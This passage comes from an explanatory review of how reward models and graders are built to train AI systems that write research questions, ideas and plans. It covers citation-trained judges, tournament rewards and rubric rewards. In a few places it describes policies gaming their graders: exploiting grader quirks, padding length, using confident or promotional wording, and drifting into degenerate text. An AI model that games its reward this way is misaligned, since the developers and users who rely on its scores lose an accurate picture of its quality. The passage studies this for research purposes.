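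Sharma, Vats and colleagues then trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO to produce IntelliAsk-32B. During training, the model generated several questions about each paper, and IntelliReward's scores served as the reward. Four expert annotators rated questions from IntelliAsk-32B and other sources on more than 100 papers, again without knowing where each question came from. Each figure is the share of yes ratings.

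| Source of the questions | Effort | Evidence | Grounding | Total (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 1.57 |
| o3 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| IntelliAsk-32B | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

IntelliAsk's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is small for a test of this size, and the human reviewers scored more than twice as high as either model. The table omits Qwen3-32B, the model IntelliAsk started from, but in direct comparisons people preferred IntelliAsk's questions to those of Qwen3-32B, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 81–96% of the time.

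Training raised the total IntelliReward score from 0.28 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for IntelliAsk. Effort rose from 0.05 to 0.23 and grounding from 0.09 to 0.20. Evidence, the quality closest to critical analysis and the one where human reviewers had their largest lead, did not improve, going from 0.13 to 0.12. This may be partly because few questions score for evidence. If none of the policy's questions about a paper do, that part of the reward is the same for all of them.

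The better questions can be impressive. One paper about a learning algorithm gave a bound on the algorithm's error but didn't specify how some terms in the bound grew. IntelliAsk generated a question about whether those terms could cancel the claimed benefit. For the same paper, OpenReviewer, a model trained to imitate human reviews, generated a question about why the paper didn't compare its method with other variants.

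Imitation also did badly in the researchers' own test. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on real reviewers' questions raised its IntelliReward score from 0.02 to 0.03, while reinforcement learning raised it to 0.17. The comparison is biased towards reinforcement learning because only that method trained directly on IntelliReward's scores.

The study used no outside annotators, so its authors supplied both the training labels and the final ratings. The results show that the policy moved toward their idea of a good question. The study did not test whether the people who wrote the reviewed papers would find the questions more useful.

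### Judges that learn from the policy's own work

IntelliReward learned from questions by several models and people, then had to judge a policy that wasn't among them. Researchers at Meta instead trained the judge on outputs from the policy it would later reward. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, did this in four steps:

1. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 solutions to each of a set of hard mathematics problems.
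2. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled the solutions correct or incorrect, which produced 18,774 examples after balancing.
3. Qwen3-32B learned to judge the solutions through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when its verdict matched the label and 0 otherwise.
4. The trained judge supplied the reward for the policy.

A model produced the labels, but the method would work the same way with human labels. The table shows the policy's average score on five mathematics competitions after training with different reward models, none of which was given reference answers.

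| Reward model | Type | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | | 35.2 |
| Athene, 8B | Scalar | 29.8 |
| Skywork-V2, 8B | Scalar | 36.0 |
| AceMath, 7B | Scalar | 36.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | Generative | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted (same model as the policy) | Generative | 38.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | Generative | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | Generative | 41.9 |
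| Qwen3-32B, trained on Qwen3-8B's solutions | Generative | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions | Generative | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on the policy's solutions | Generative | 43.4 |

The generative judges did better overall, but many were also much larger than the scalar models, and Llama's result shows that written reasoning isn't enough. The versions of Qwen3-32B allow a cleaner comparison. Training the judge on the policy's own solutions helped by 1.5 points, while training it on other models' solutions left the policy slightly worse off than simple prompting. These differences are small, but all three trained judges became more accurate on solutions like those they were trained on. Meta's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model*, a summary of the same work, attributes the failure to poor generalization.

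A judge also needs to be more capable than the policy. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to judge its own solutions, its judgements barely improved, and the policy scored a point lower than when the judge was left untrained.

The experiment on open-ended requests used only an untrained judge. Qwen3-1.7B compared pairs of its own responses, and training this way on 1,000 chat prompts raised its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 37.5% to 43.9%. Training with the Skywork reward model instead raised it to 43.0%. The advantage of a trained judge is therefore unproven on tasks without a right answer.

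Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used self-grading on a much larger model in 2025. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* gives writing a research report as an example of a task usually considered non-verifiable, and describes a policy that acts as its own critic on such tasks. The critic first learned from collections of human preferences. During reinforcement learning, it compared pairs of the policy's responses against three sets of rubrics:

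- Core rubrics cover clarity and relevance, engaging conversation, and an objective tone.
- Prescriptive rubrics ban two tricks that can win over a judge, namely opening with praise for the user and explaining why the response is good.
- Rubrics for particular situations came from human annotators. Breunig, in *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better*, notes that Moonshot AI didn't publish them.

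Meta finished training its judge before it began training the policy, but Kimi K2's critic was updated throughout policy training. The updates came from tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, on the theory that learning to judge these would improve the critic's judgement on other tasks. Kimi K2 led a creative-writing leaderboard when Breunig wrote about it, but the leaderboard ranked finished models, so we can't tell from it how much the self-grading contributed.

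The published rubrics would suit literature reviews badly. None of them includes a criterion for whether evidence supports a claim. Breunig reports that Moonshot AI acknowledges the rubrics encourage confident answers even where the truth is uncertain, partly because they discourage the model from qualifying its claims. A sentence such as "the trials are too small to settle this" could rank below a firmer claim that the evidence doesn't support.

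### Choosing the labels

Researchers who annotate outputs for their own study know exactly what each quality means and can apply it consistently. But four people who designed a rubric together are likely to overlook whatever it leaves out. A language model can label thousands of outputs at little cost, as in Meta's experiment, but the reward model then learns its mistakes. That is a bigger risk for insight than for mathematics, where a right answer limits how far off the labels can be.

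Specialists are the obvious judges of research reports, but they are slow. At the pace of the experts in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, judging 1,000 pairs of reports would take about 260 hours, or nearly 800 if three experts judged each pair. Scientific Judge avoids this work by learning from citation counts. Written feedback takes longer than picking the better report but carries more information.

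Developers also have to decide what annotators should record. Annotators can choose the better of two reports without a shared scale, but their choice doesn't show whether either report is good or why one is better. Rating separate qualities avoids both problems. Sharma, Vats and colleagues began with a scale from 1 to 5, but after a quarter of the annotation, more than 85% of the ratings were at or near either end, so they switched to yes-or-no ratings. Those may not suit long reports, which can be good in one section and poor in the next.

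A trained generative reward model can score outputs one at a time or compare them, but comparing them takes more judgements. Aggarwal and colleagues found that the extra judgements kept improving results on difficult chat prompts, while results on other prompts mostly stopped improving once the model compared pairs.

The number of labels needed depends on how much of the model is being trained. A few hundred were enough for IntelliReward because most of the model was frozen. Testing can require more labels than training. With 100 test questions, a measured accuracy of 72% has a margin of error of about nine points, and reducing that to one point would take nearly 8,000 questions.

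### Testing on unfamiliar fields and writers

The simplest test holds out some labels at random, but this can overstate a reward model's accuracy. If two questions about the same paper are split between the training and test sets, the model has already seen the paper. It may also have learned to recognize who or what wrote each question. In the IntelliAsk data, questions from human reviewers scored 1.57 on average and those from Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.05, so a reward model that only recognized Qwen's style could rank many pairs correctly. It would be useless as a reward for Qwen, because Qwen's outputs are compared only with one another.

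A stricter test holds out whole categories of data from training. To test the reward model on an unfamiliar field, developers can train it on medicine and economics and test it on physics. To test it on unfamiliar writers, they can hold out every output from one language model, or compare only outputs by the same writer. They can also hold out one annotator's judgements to see whether the reward model has learned a shared standard or one person's taste. IntelliReward's published accuracy comes from papers submitted to a single machine-learning conference, so it is weak evidence of how well the model would judge a question about a clinical trial.

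Scores can also shift between tests for reasons unrelated to quality, so comparisons are safer within a single test than across tests. IntelliReward gave GPT-5's questions an average score of 0.45 on one set of papers and 1.27 on another. The sampling settings may also have differed between the two tests.

### When accuracy is not enough

A reward model can pass all these tests and still train a policy poorly. Accuracy measures only whether the better output gets the higher score, not how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model whose scores barely differ across the policy's likely outputs makes training slow, however accurate it is. The minimum time to reach a given improvement is inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance, which is the average squared distance of those scores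 from their mean. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore makes that minimum ten times as long.

To test this, researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. They used an existing reward model in place of true human preference so they could measure accuracy exactly. All scores were on a common scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other models' outputs |
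|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's outputs | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on other models' outputs | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect ranking, with scores squeezed together | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the perfectly accurate reward model improved true quality less than training with less accurate ones. Across the reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true quality after one pass through the training prompts, while accuracy on other models' outputs correlated at −0.51. The average of accuracy and variance predicted the gain best, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was designed to fail, so the negative correlation isn't a general rule.

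This experiment trains with RLOO, which, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Dividing would undo a simple shrinking of the scores, but it wouldn't help with a real reward model whose small score gaps are mostly noise.

A checker can agree with people on most of a set of difficult cases and still make the policy worse. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a policy with three programs that checked whether a mathematical answer matched the reference. One of them, general-verifier, agreed with people on 83% of 168 test cases, but training with it lowered the policy's average score from 13.3 to 9.5. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with people on 95% and raised the average to 31.8. The researchers conclude that even a slightly imperfect checker can badly damage training.

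Their third checker, which used fixed rules, complicates that conclusion because it agreed with people on only 6% of the cases yet raised the average to 16.3. The researchers had chosen cases where this checker disagreed with a stronger model, so the agreement percentages describe unusual answers rather than the ones a policy typically writes.

A more useful test would use groups of outputs from the policy that developers intend to train. Experts would rank the outputs within each group, and developers would check whether the reward model's rankings matched and whether its scores differed by more than they do when it scores the same output repeatedly. Developers would need to repeat the test for each new policy, because Razin and colleagues found that the best reward model for one language model wasn't the best for another. Large score differences are also not enough on their own. Of the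 four public reward models in that experiment, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own scores the most, but true quality did not rise to match because the reward model was inaccurate.

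## Learning quality from citations, later papers and researchers' preferences

Experts would need hundreds of hours to compare 1,000 pairs of research reports, but scientists already judge one another's work, without being paid to label it, when they choose which papers to cite and build on. Two of the designs below turn these choices into rewards. A third, TIGER, still collects ratings, but from the researcher who will use the output. All three train models to write short research ideas instead of full reports. Short ideas are quicker to compare, but judging them depends mostly on insight, which is hard to define in a rubric.

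### Training a judge on citation counts

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a paper's potential impact as the total citations it can be expected to collect over an unlimited future. Nobody can observe this total, so the labels come from citations to date. The researchers formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million preprints published through 2024. The two papers in a pair come from the same subfield and about the same time, and the one with more citations counts as better. It must lead by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own count, so a paper with 26 citations beats one with 18. Physics papers make up 83% of the pairs.

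The resulting model, Scientific Judge, is a generative reward model. It receives the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which paper has more citations. During GRPO training, it receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The main test uses 1,000 pairs with wider citation gaps, of at least 32 citations and at least 50%. The model sees each pair in both orders and has to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Training raised the 30-billion-parameter version from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which had no special training for the task, scored 81.6%. The trained model's 11-pair lead comes from physics and mathematics. GPT-5.4 was ahead in computer science, 87.5% to 83.5%.

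Tong and colleagues also tested the 30-billion-parameter version on newer papers, on another field, and on measures other than citations.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers through 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Papers from September to December 2025 only | 194 | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
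| Reviewers' scores at the ICLR conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention (Altmetric score) | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The result for late 2025 is the most convincing, because the underlying Qwen model came out in July 2025 and its original training data can't have included those papers. Transfer between fields was weaker. A version trained only on computer science reached 70.9% on physics, compared with 81.2% for the version trained on every field.

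The high score on ICLR reviews is partly due to easy pairs. The researchers kept only the top and bottom tenth of submissions each year, and the two papers in a pair differed by a median of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale.

### What else a citation count measures

Citations are a good label for quality only if better papers attract more of them, all else being equal, but papers usually differ in other ways that affect citations. Matching papers by subfield and date removes some large differences. Within a subfield, though, a paper on a popular topic has many more potential citers than an equally good paper on a neglected one. Fame also affects citations. Scientific Judge doesn't see authors' names, but if famous laboratories favour certain topics or a certain style of abstract, it can learn to reward those instead of quality.

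Tong and colleagues built a control for each problem. To test for fame, they made 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same subfield and quarter. To test for topic, they used a language model to find 245 pairs with closely related titles and abstracts. Training still improved accuracy on both sets, by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points across two sizes of model. On the main test the gain had been 13.0 points for the 30-billion-parameter version and 19.2 for the 4-billion one, so the smaller model may have relied partly on cues about topic or author. (The sets also differ in difficulty, so this comparison is rough.)

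The researchers acknowledge that these controls reduce the bias but do not remove it. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of peer review, goes further by adjusting citations for how widely each paper's authors had been cited before, but still treats the result as a proxy for quality.

A more basic problem is that only finished papers have citations. *Merit or networks?* (2026) scored papers separately for the quality of the idea and of its execution, and found that execution predicted citations about five times as strongly. Its measure of idea quality was learned from what leading journals publish, so the exact ratio isn't very reliable. But if the finding is even roughly right, a model trained on citations learns a good deal about execution, which doesn't yet exist for a proposed idea.

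The labels also miss work that the field takes years to appreciate. A paper from late 2024 had only about a year to collect citations before the researchers counted them. Tong and colleagues suggest modelling how citations accumulate, which might catch some of these cases.

Scientific Judge's developers interpret its transfer to review scores and online attention as a sign that it has learned something general about scientific value. The review scores support this interpretation, since reviewers read a paper before its citations accumulate. The Altmetric result is more ambiguous because Altmetric counts mentions in places such as news stories and social media, so success there could equally mean that the model has learned what gets noticed.

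### Rewarding ideas with a tournament

Scientific Judge compares two papers and doesn't score one alone. To get a reward for each idea, Tong and colleagues hold a tournament within the group that GRPO samples. Every idea meets every other, and its reward is the share of comparisons it wins:

$$r_i = \frac{\text{wins of idea } i}{G-1}$$

In a group of $G=4$ ideas, an idea that beats two of the other three gets 0.67. If the verdicts are consistent, the four ideas get 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A judge that scored the ideas one at a time might have given three of them the same score, such as 7.

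But a tournament, like GRPO's division by the standard deviation, discards the size of the differences, so it can still amplify chance verdicts on nearly identical ideas. The average reward is also 0.5 in every group, regardless of the ideas' quality, so developers can't use it to tell whether the policy is improving.

The policy trained this way is Scientific Thinker. It receives the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. Training used 4,000 such papers. For each paper, Scientific Thinker wrote eight ideas, and the 4-billion-parameter version of Scientific Judge picked the better idea in each of the 28 possible pairs.

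Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then judged the trained policy's ideas by majority vote, without human judges. The models predicted which of two papers would have more citations, as Scientific Judge had done during training.

| Reward model during training | Win rate over the untrained 30B policy | Same, for papers from after the training period |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, without citation training | 73.0% | 70.5% |
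| Scientific Judge, 4B | 81.5% | 83.0% |

Much of the improvement over 50% appeared when the reward model had never trained on citations, and training on them added 8.5 to 12.5 points. Scientific Thinker's average win rate against ideas from the three models used as judges rose from 30.3% to 54.2%, though it still lost to Gemini 3 Pro more often than it won.

Tong and colleagues defend the panel by noting that its majority vote picked the more cited paper in 84.4% of their test pairs. Those pairs were real papers with wide citation gaps, whereas ideas that follow from the same seed paper are probably much closer together. A panel that never checks the literature can also misjudge originality. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) points out that such a judge can reward an idea for hiding earlier work and penalize one that cites it. In its pilot study, a judge treated a citation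 as a sign that an idea lacked originality.

A policy may also find one kind of idea that wins and keep proposing it. Win rates wouldn't reveal this, because each comparison covers only one pair of ideas. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) therefore uses Scientific Judge alongside measures of originality relative to the literature and variety across the whole set of ideas.

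### Tournaments for longer outputs

Comparing every pair is practical for abstracts but takes a lot of compute for long reports. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, tried several formats with fewer comparisons on travel-planning tasks. A simple knockout can eliminate a strong output early if it meets a stronger one, so they seed the draw. The policy produces one output without random sampling, and the judge compares each of the other seven with it to get a provisional ranking. A knockout follows, with the top seed meeting the bottom one. This takes 14 comparisons instead of 28, and the trained policy's win rate was 32.5%, compared with 32.9% when the judge compared every pair.

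On research tasks, the same tournament method reached a win rate of 64.3%, compared with 25.2% for GRPO with individual scores. But the win rates cover only finished answers, and the policy trained on individual scores finished a valid answer only 17% of the time. The tournament's judge also saw the agent's reasoning and searches, while the judge that gave individual scores saw only the final answer. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference came from the tournament itself.

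*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared reward schemes more closely by training a 7-billion-parameter research agent under each, with the same rubrics and judge. After one pass through the data, the agent trained on three repeated knockout tournaments scored 52.3 on DeepResearch Bench. Comparing all pairs of reports gave 46.3, and five ways of scoring reports individually averaged 39.0. After a second pass, the best individual scoring method had caught up with all-pairs comparison at about 51, and the best tournament method reached 55.1.

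The ranking among the tournaments was erratic. After the first pass, four repeats scored six points lower than three, which is hard to explain except as noise between single training runs. The results favour comparison over individual scores. But the same model supplied the rewards and judged the final reports, so the results don't show that people would prefer those reports.

### Predicting the insight of a real later paper

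A published paper can also serve as an answer key. In *GIANTS*, He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026) give a model summaries of two "parent" papers and ask it to predict the central insight of a later paper that built on both. For example, one parent might show that deep neural networks can choose promising actions, and the other that a program can improve by playing against itself. The model would then have to predict AlphaGo's insight, which was to combine the two. The task trains the model to draw conclusions that neither source contains, a skill that literature reviews need.

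To build the dataset from 17,839 papers, Gemini 2.5 Flash read each one, picked two parent papers and explained what combining them made possible. Gemini 3 Pro then rewrote the explanation as a standalone insight. The dataset excludes papers with fewer than two citations and, when several papers share the same parents, keeps only the most cited one.

During training, the policy writes eight insights for each pair of parents, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rates each from 1 to 10 for its similarity to the real one. An insight that shares the real one's topic scores 3 or 4, one that partly overlaps but misses a core mechanism scores 5 or 6, and a strong match scores at least 7. The researchers used a different model, Gemini 3 Pro, for the final test to make it less likely that the policy would succeed by exploiting the quirks of one grader.

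The policy, GIANTS-4B, trained on 10,335 examples about language technology from before July 2023. The test covered later papers in many fields.

| Model | Average similarity (1–10) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.43 |
| Qwen3-4B (starting model) | 4.75 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to imitate real insights | 5.01 |
| Same, with written reasoning | 5.05 |
| GIANTS-4B | 5.97 |

Reinforcement learning helped much more than imitation, and the improvement extended to fields the policy hadn't trained on and to cases where neither parent had appeared in training. But the average was just under 6, so a typical prediction still missed part of the central idea.

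The two graders come from the same company and may share preferences. He-Yueya and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-14B as the grader, and it also ranked GIANTS-4B first, by a somewhat smaller margin. Two doctoral students then rated 30 pairs of insights. Excluding ties, they judged GIANTS-4B's insight closer to the real one than the starting model's in 89.7% of pairs. In a separate study of 15 pairs, two students also found its insights conceptually clearer. These studies are small, but they are some evidence that the policy learned more than how to get high scores from Gemini.

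Memorization could explain some of the scores. The starting model dates from 2025, so its original training data may have included many of the later papers. The starting model had the same advantage and scored lower, but reinforcement learning might have improved the policy's recall of real papers as well as its ability to combine ideas.

The larger objection is that the reward penalizes good ideas that differ from the published one. Two papers can lead to many good ideas, but the dataset contains only the one that somebody pursued, published and got cited for. A model that combined AlphaGo's two parent papers into a sound plan for controlling robots would score poorly. The grader's instructions explicitly tell it to lower the rating of an insight that proposes a new framework or direction.

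He-Yueya and colleagues accept that the real insight is only one of many possible continuations, but defend it as a measurable target. As a check outside their own metric, they used Scientific Judge, which ranked GIANTS-4B's insights above the starting model's in 68% of comparisons. This suggests the policy learned more than how to match particular papers, although this check has the biases of citations instead of those of similarity. Training on citation preferences transferred poorly to predicting insights. A 4-billion-parameter Scientific Thinker scored well below GIANTS-4B on that task, even when it received both parent papers.

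*Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence. Its test compares a generated idea with a real idea with the same research goal, and gives the comparison more weight if the real idea was highly cited for its year.

### Learning one researcher's taste

Citations and published papers average over thousands of people, who may want different things. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a separate reward model and policy for each researcher. Five language models each wrote one idea for each of 400 requests that people had submitted to Hypogenic AI, an idea-generation service. Two doctoral researchers rated all 2,000 ideas from −2 to 2. So did three language models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, each treated as a researcher with its own preferences.

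A separate reward model, based on Qwen3.8-27B, was trained on each rater's scores. On held-out requests, the reward models for the two people ordered pairs of ideas correctly 76.6% and 80.0% of the time. Each person's reward model also did fairly well on the other person's ratings, at about 75%. Reward models trained on the language models' ratings did much worse on the two people's ratings, at between 46% and 67%. They also received a literature review that the others didn't, which may account for part of the gap. Still, the results give reason not to assume that a language model's judgment can replace a scientist's.

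A reward model trained on ratings can easily learn to reward confident wording. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) finds that writing style sways language models when they judge research ideas. To counter this, TIGER has another model rewrite every idea in plain, restrained language. The rewriter removes words such as "revolutionary" and any certainty that the text doesn't support, but is instructed to leave the scientific content unchanged. The reward model scores only the rewritten version, so the policy gains little from promotional language.

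A second judge reads the original idea alongside the literature review. It gives 0 to 4 points for each of five qualities: faithfulness to earlier work, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. The full reward is

$$R = s_{\text{taste}} - \sum_{d=1}^{5}\frac{4-s_d}{4} - p_{\text{format}} - p_{\text{length}}$$

where $s_{\text{taste}}$ is the reward model's score and $s_d$ is the second judge's score for quality $d$. An idea that gets 3 points for every quality loses 1.25. Invalid formatting costs 2 points, and so does an idea of at least 4,000 characters, twice the permitted length. Faithfulness covers a fault that Scientific Thinker's reward doesn't directly penalize, which is presenting the hoped-for result of a study as if someone had already obtained it.

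To see what each part contributed, Gu and colleagues retrained the policy for Terra without that part and had Terra choose between ideas from the full and reduced versions on 76 new requests.

| Part removed | Terra preferred the full version |
|---|---|
| Second judge's five penalties | 69 of 76 |
| Taste score | 51 of 76 |
| Neutral rewriting | 45 of 76 |

The second judge mattered most. Without it, the policy was trained to score well on a model of Terra's preferences, and Terra itself rejected the results nine times out of ten. The taste score clearly helped too. The benefit of rewriting is less certain, because a split of 45 to 31 could plausibly be chance, and Gu and colleagues have not yet checked how well the rewriter preserves an idea's content.

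The evidence from people is weaker. The two doctoral researchers each compared ideas from the policy trained for them with GPT-4.1's, and preferred their policy's ideas in 19 of 30 and 17 of 30 comparisons. Even the combined result, 36 of 60, could be due to chance. Each language model preferred the policy trained on its own ratings to the policies trained for the other two models, but that test didn't include the researchers.

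The policies meant for people may also reflect those people's taste less than the design intends. Gu and colleagues subtract the second judge's penalties in the same way for every policy, and these can add up to five points. The human ratings span only four points, while the taste scale for the language models' policies spans seven, so the second judge has more influence over the policies meant for people.

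### How narrow one person's taste can be

One person's ratings also reflect that person's biases. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that evaluators considered AI-generated ideas more feasible and more likely to be true, but less novel, when the ideas resembled their own work. A reward model trained on such ratings would probably favour familiar approaches. Gu and colleagues argue that ideas should suit the person who will pursue them, and they aren't trying to define good research for everyone. Their argument is a reasonable defence of a personal assistant, but it doesn't justify training a general research model on one person's taste.

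*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines shared and personal judgment. Its system scores every proposal on the same six criteria, including novelty, depth and generality, and starts with weights that represent the wider field's preferences. It then adjusts those weights and adds rules for each researcher from only 15 comparisons, whereas TIGER needs 2,000 ratings. Averaging researchers' votes would have hidden some of their disagreements. In quantum computing, researchers sometimes made opposite choices between the same two proposals, typically when each was stronger on different criteria.

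The system also learns from what happened after a proposal, but only during training. If later evidence shows that a high novelty score rested on unsupported claims, a teacher model can tighten the scoring rules. When the system judges a new proposal, it uses only what was known at the time.

### Whether the ideas work

The Scientific Thinker, GIANTS and TIGER studies did not carry out any of the ideas their models generated. Tong and colleagues list this as a limitation, and Gu and colleagues write that measuring scientific impact would require doing the proposed research.

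In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas that came either from a language model or from human experts. Reviewers had rated the language model's ideas higher beforehand, but once there were results to review, their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas. The model had not been trained on rewards learned from citations, later papers or researchers' preferences, so the study doesn't show whether such training would narrow or widen the gap.

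GIANTS is partly protected against rewarding ideas that can't be carried out, because every target insight comes from a completed study. A prediction that fully matched the target would describe feasible work, but one that missed a core mechanism might not. Scientific Judge also learned from completed studies, whose abstracts report real findings. But Scientific Thinker is instructed to write its abstract as if for an ordinary academic paper, and the judge cannot tell whether the findings in it are real.

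## Using the reward to train a research model

Training a model with a rubric requires choosing the criteria, the grader, a length limit and a stopping point. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) at Meta and several universities measured the effects of many of these choices while training a language model to write research plans. A researcher gives the model a goal and any constraints, and the model proposes a way to pursue the goal. Because the researcher has already decided what is worth studying, the reward only has to measure the quality of the plan.

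The main policy was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters. It wrote its plans without searching, so this is a simpler case than training a deep research agent.

### From a published paper to ten criteria

A finished paper records the problem its authors faced and how they solved it. Goel and colleagues used language models to turn each paper into a training example:

1. Llama-4-Maverick reads the paper and describes up to three insights behind the work.
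2. For each insight, it writes a research goal that describes the authors' situation before they had the insight. It also writes 15 draft criteria and a reference plan that summarizes the paper's own solution.
3. Claude 4 Sonnet cuts the 15 criteria to 10 and scores the goal, the criteria and the reference plan. The highest-scoring example from each paper goes into the dataset.

The criteria are meant to cover features that any valid plan needs, so the prompt rules out trivial details and specific results that nobody could have predicted.

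One goal is to find an automated way to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Five of its ten criteria restate requirements in the goal, such as working for a large number of tools. The other five cover points the policy has to supply itself, such as trying each tool in varied ways and deciding when to stop revising. One criterion requires the paper's own approach, trial and error that imitates how people learn to use tools, so a sound plan that took a different approach would lose credit for that criterion.

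The machine-learning training set has 6,872 goals, each from a different conference paper. Two other sets cover medicine and preprints in eight quantitative subjects, and the researchers trained a separate model on each. Experts later reviewed the machine-learning criteria and rated 84% as at least necessary for a good plan.

### Why a model can grade its own plans

The grader is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. It has no more general knowledge than the policy, but it receives the ten criteria and the reference plan, which the policy never sees. Checking whether a plan for revising documentation has a stopping rule, when a criterion asks for one, is much easier than realizing that the plan needs one. Hiding the criteria also prevents the policy from writing a sentence to satisfy each one.

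A frozen grader applies the same standard throughout training, unlike Kimi K2's critic, which kept changing. But it also never gets better at detecting faults, so the policy can still exploit any fault the grader misses at the start.

Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B were poor, lenient graders, so Goel and colleagues trained both with the Qwen model as the grader rather than having each model grade its own plans. According to a jury of three stronger models, the share of criteria met rose from 4.9% to 18.5% for Llama's plans and from 12.0% to 16.7% for Gemma's.

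The project also relied on models outside the reward. Llama-4-Maverick wrote the criteria, and Claude 4 Sonnet filtered the data and helped the researchers decide when to stop. A developer whose own model is the strongest available would need people for some of that work.

### Seven guidelines within each criterion

A plan can mention everything a criterion asks for without dealing with it properly. For each criterion, the grader therefore finds the relevant part of the plan and checks it against seven general guidelines:

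- It covers everything the criterion asks for.
- It is detailed and specific enough to carry out.
- It has no overlooked flaw that would defeat its purpose.
- It gives convincing reasons for the approach.
- It doesn't take more money or effort than necessary.
- It raises no ethical problems.
- It is consistent with the rest of the plan.

The grader lists the guidelines violated by the part of the plan that addresses a criterion, and the criterion counts as met only if the list is empty. For example, if a criterion requires the method to work with different language models, the sentence "we will test the method on several models" addresses it but names no models and no measure of success. This violates the second guideline, so the plan gets no credit for that criterion.

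The grader also has to list the plan's weaknesses before applying the criteria. This made the Qwen grader stricter and brought its scores closer to Claude's.

### Calculating the reward

The ten criteria have equal weight, unlike those in the weighted formula for rubrics. The reward is the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or lacks the tags that mark where it begins and ends:

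$$R = \frac{\text{criteria met}}{\text{total criteria}} - \text{format penalty}$$

A plan that meets eight of the ten criteria earns 0.8. If the same plan runs to 751 words, it breaks the length limit and earns 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. A plan over the limit can earn at most 0, the same as a short plan that meets no criteria, so extra content can never make up for breaking the limit.

GRPO makes the penalty even stronger. Suppose all eight plans in a group each meet eight criteria, but one is too long. The mean reward is 0.675 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the long plan gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven each get +0.38.

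Goel and colleagues added the limit after plans grew much longer in early runs, because rubrics and model graders both tend to give longer plans higher scores. The limit applies only to the final plan, not to any reasoning the policy writes first. The starting model already stayed within the limit more than 99% of the time, so the penalty mainly prevents plans from growing during training.

### What each choice contributed

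To save time, the researchers compared training methods on a smaller policy, Qwen3-4B. The table shows the share of criteria that its plans met according to Claude 4 Sonnet.

| Training method | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.0% |
| Imitation of the reference plans | 3.4% |
| 4B grader without the reference plan, KL penalty | 20.0% |
| 4B grader, KL penalty | 21.7% |
| 30B grader, KL penalty | 23.3% |
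| 30B grader, no KL penalty | 29.7% |
| Same, but with general guidelines only | 20.9% |
| Same, but with specific criteria only | 19.8% |
| Same, but with unfiltered training data | 28.8% |

Removing the KL penalty added 6.4 points, even though its coefficient had been only 0.001. The researchers read some of the resulting plans and found more specific details, fewer unsupported claims and no obvious reward hacking. Other protections remained, including the word limit and checks by a stronger grader. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite search queries. They used a much larger coefficient, 0.1, to stop the model from drifting into degenerate text that would score well on their rubric.

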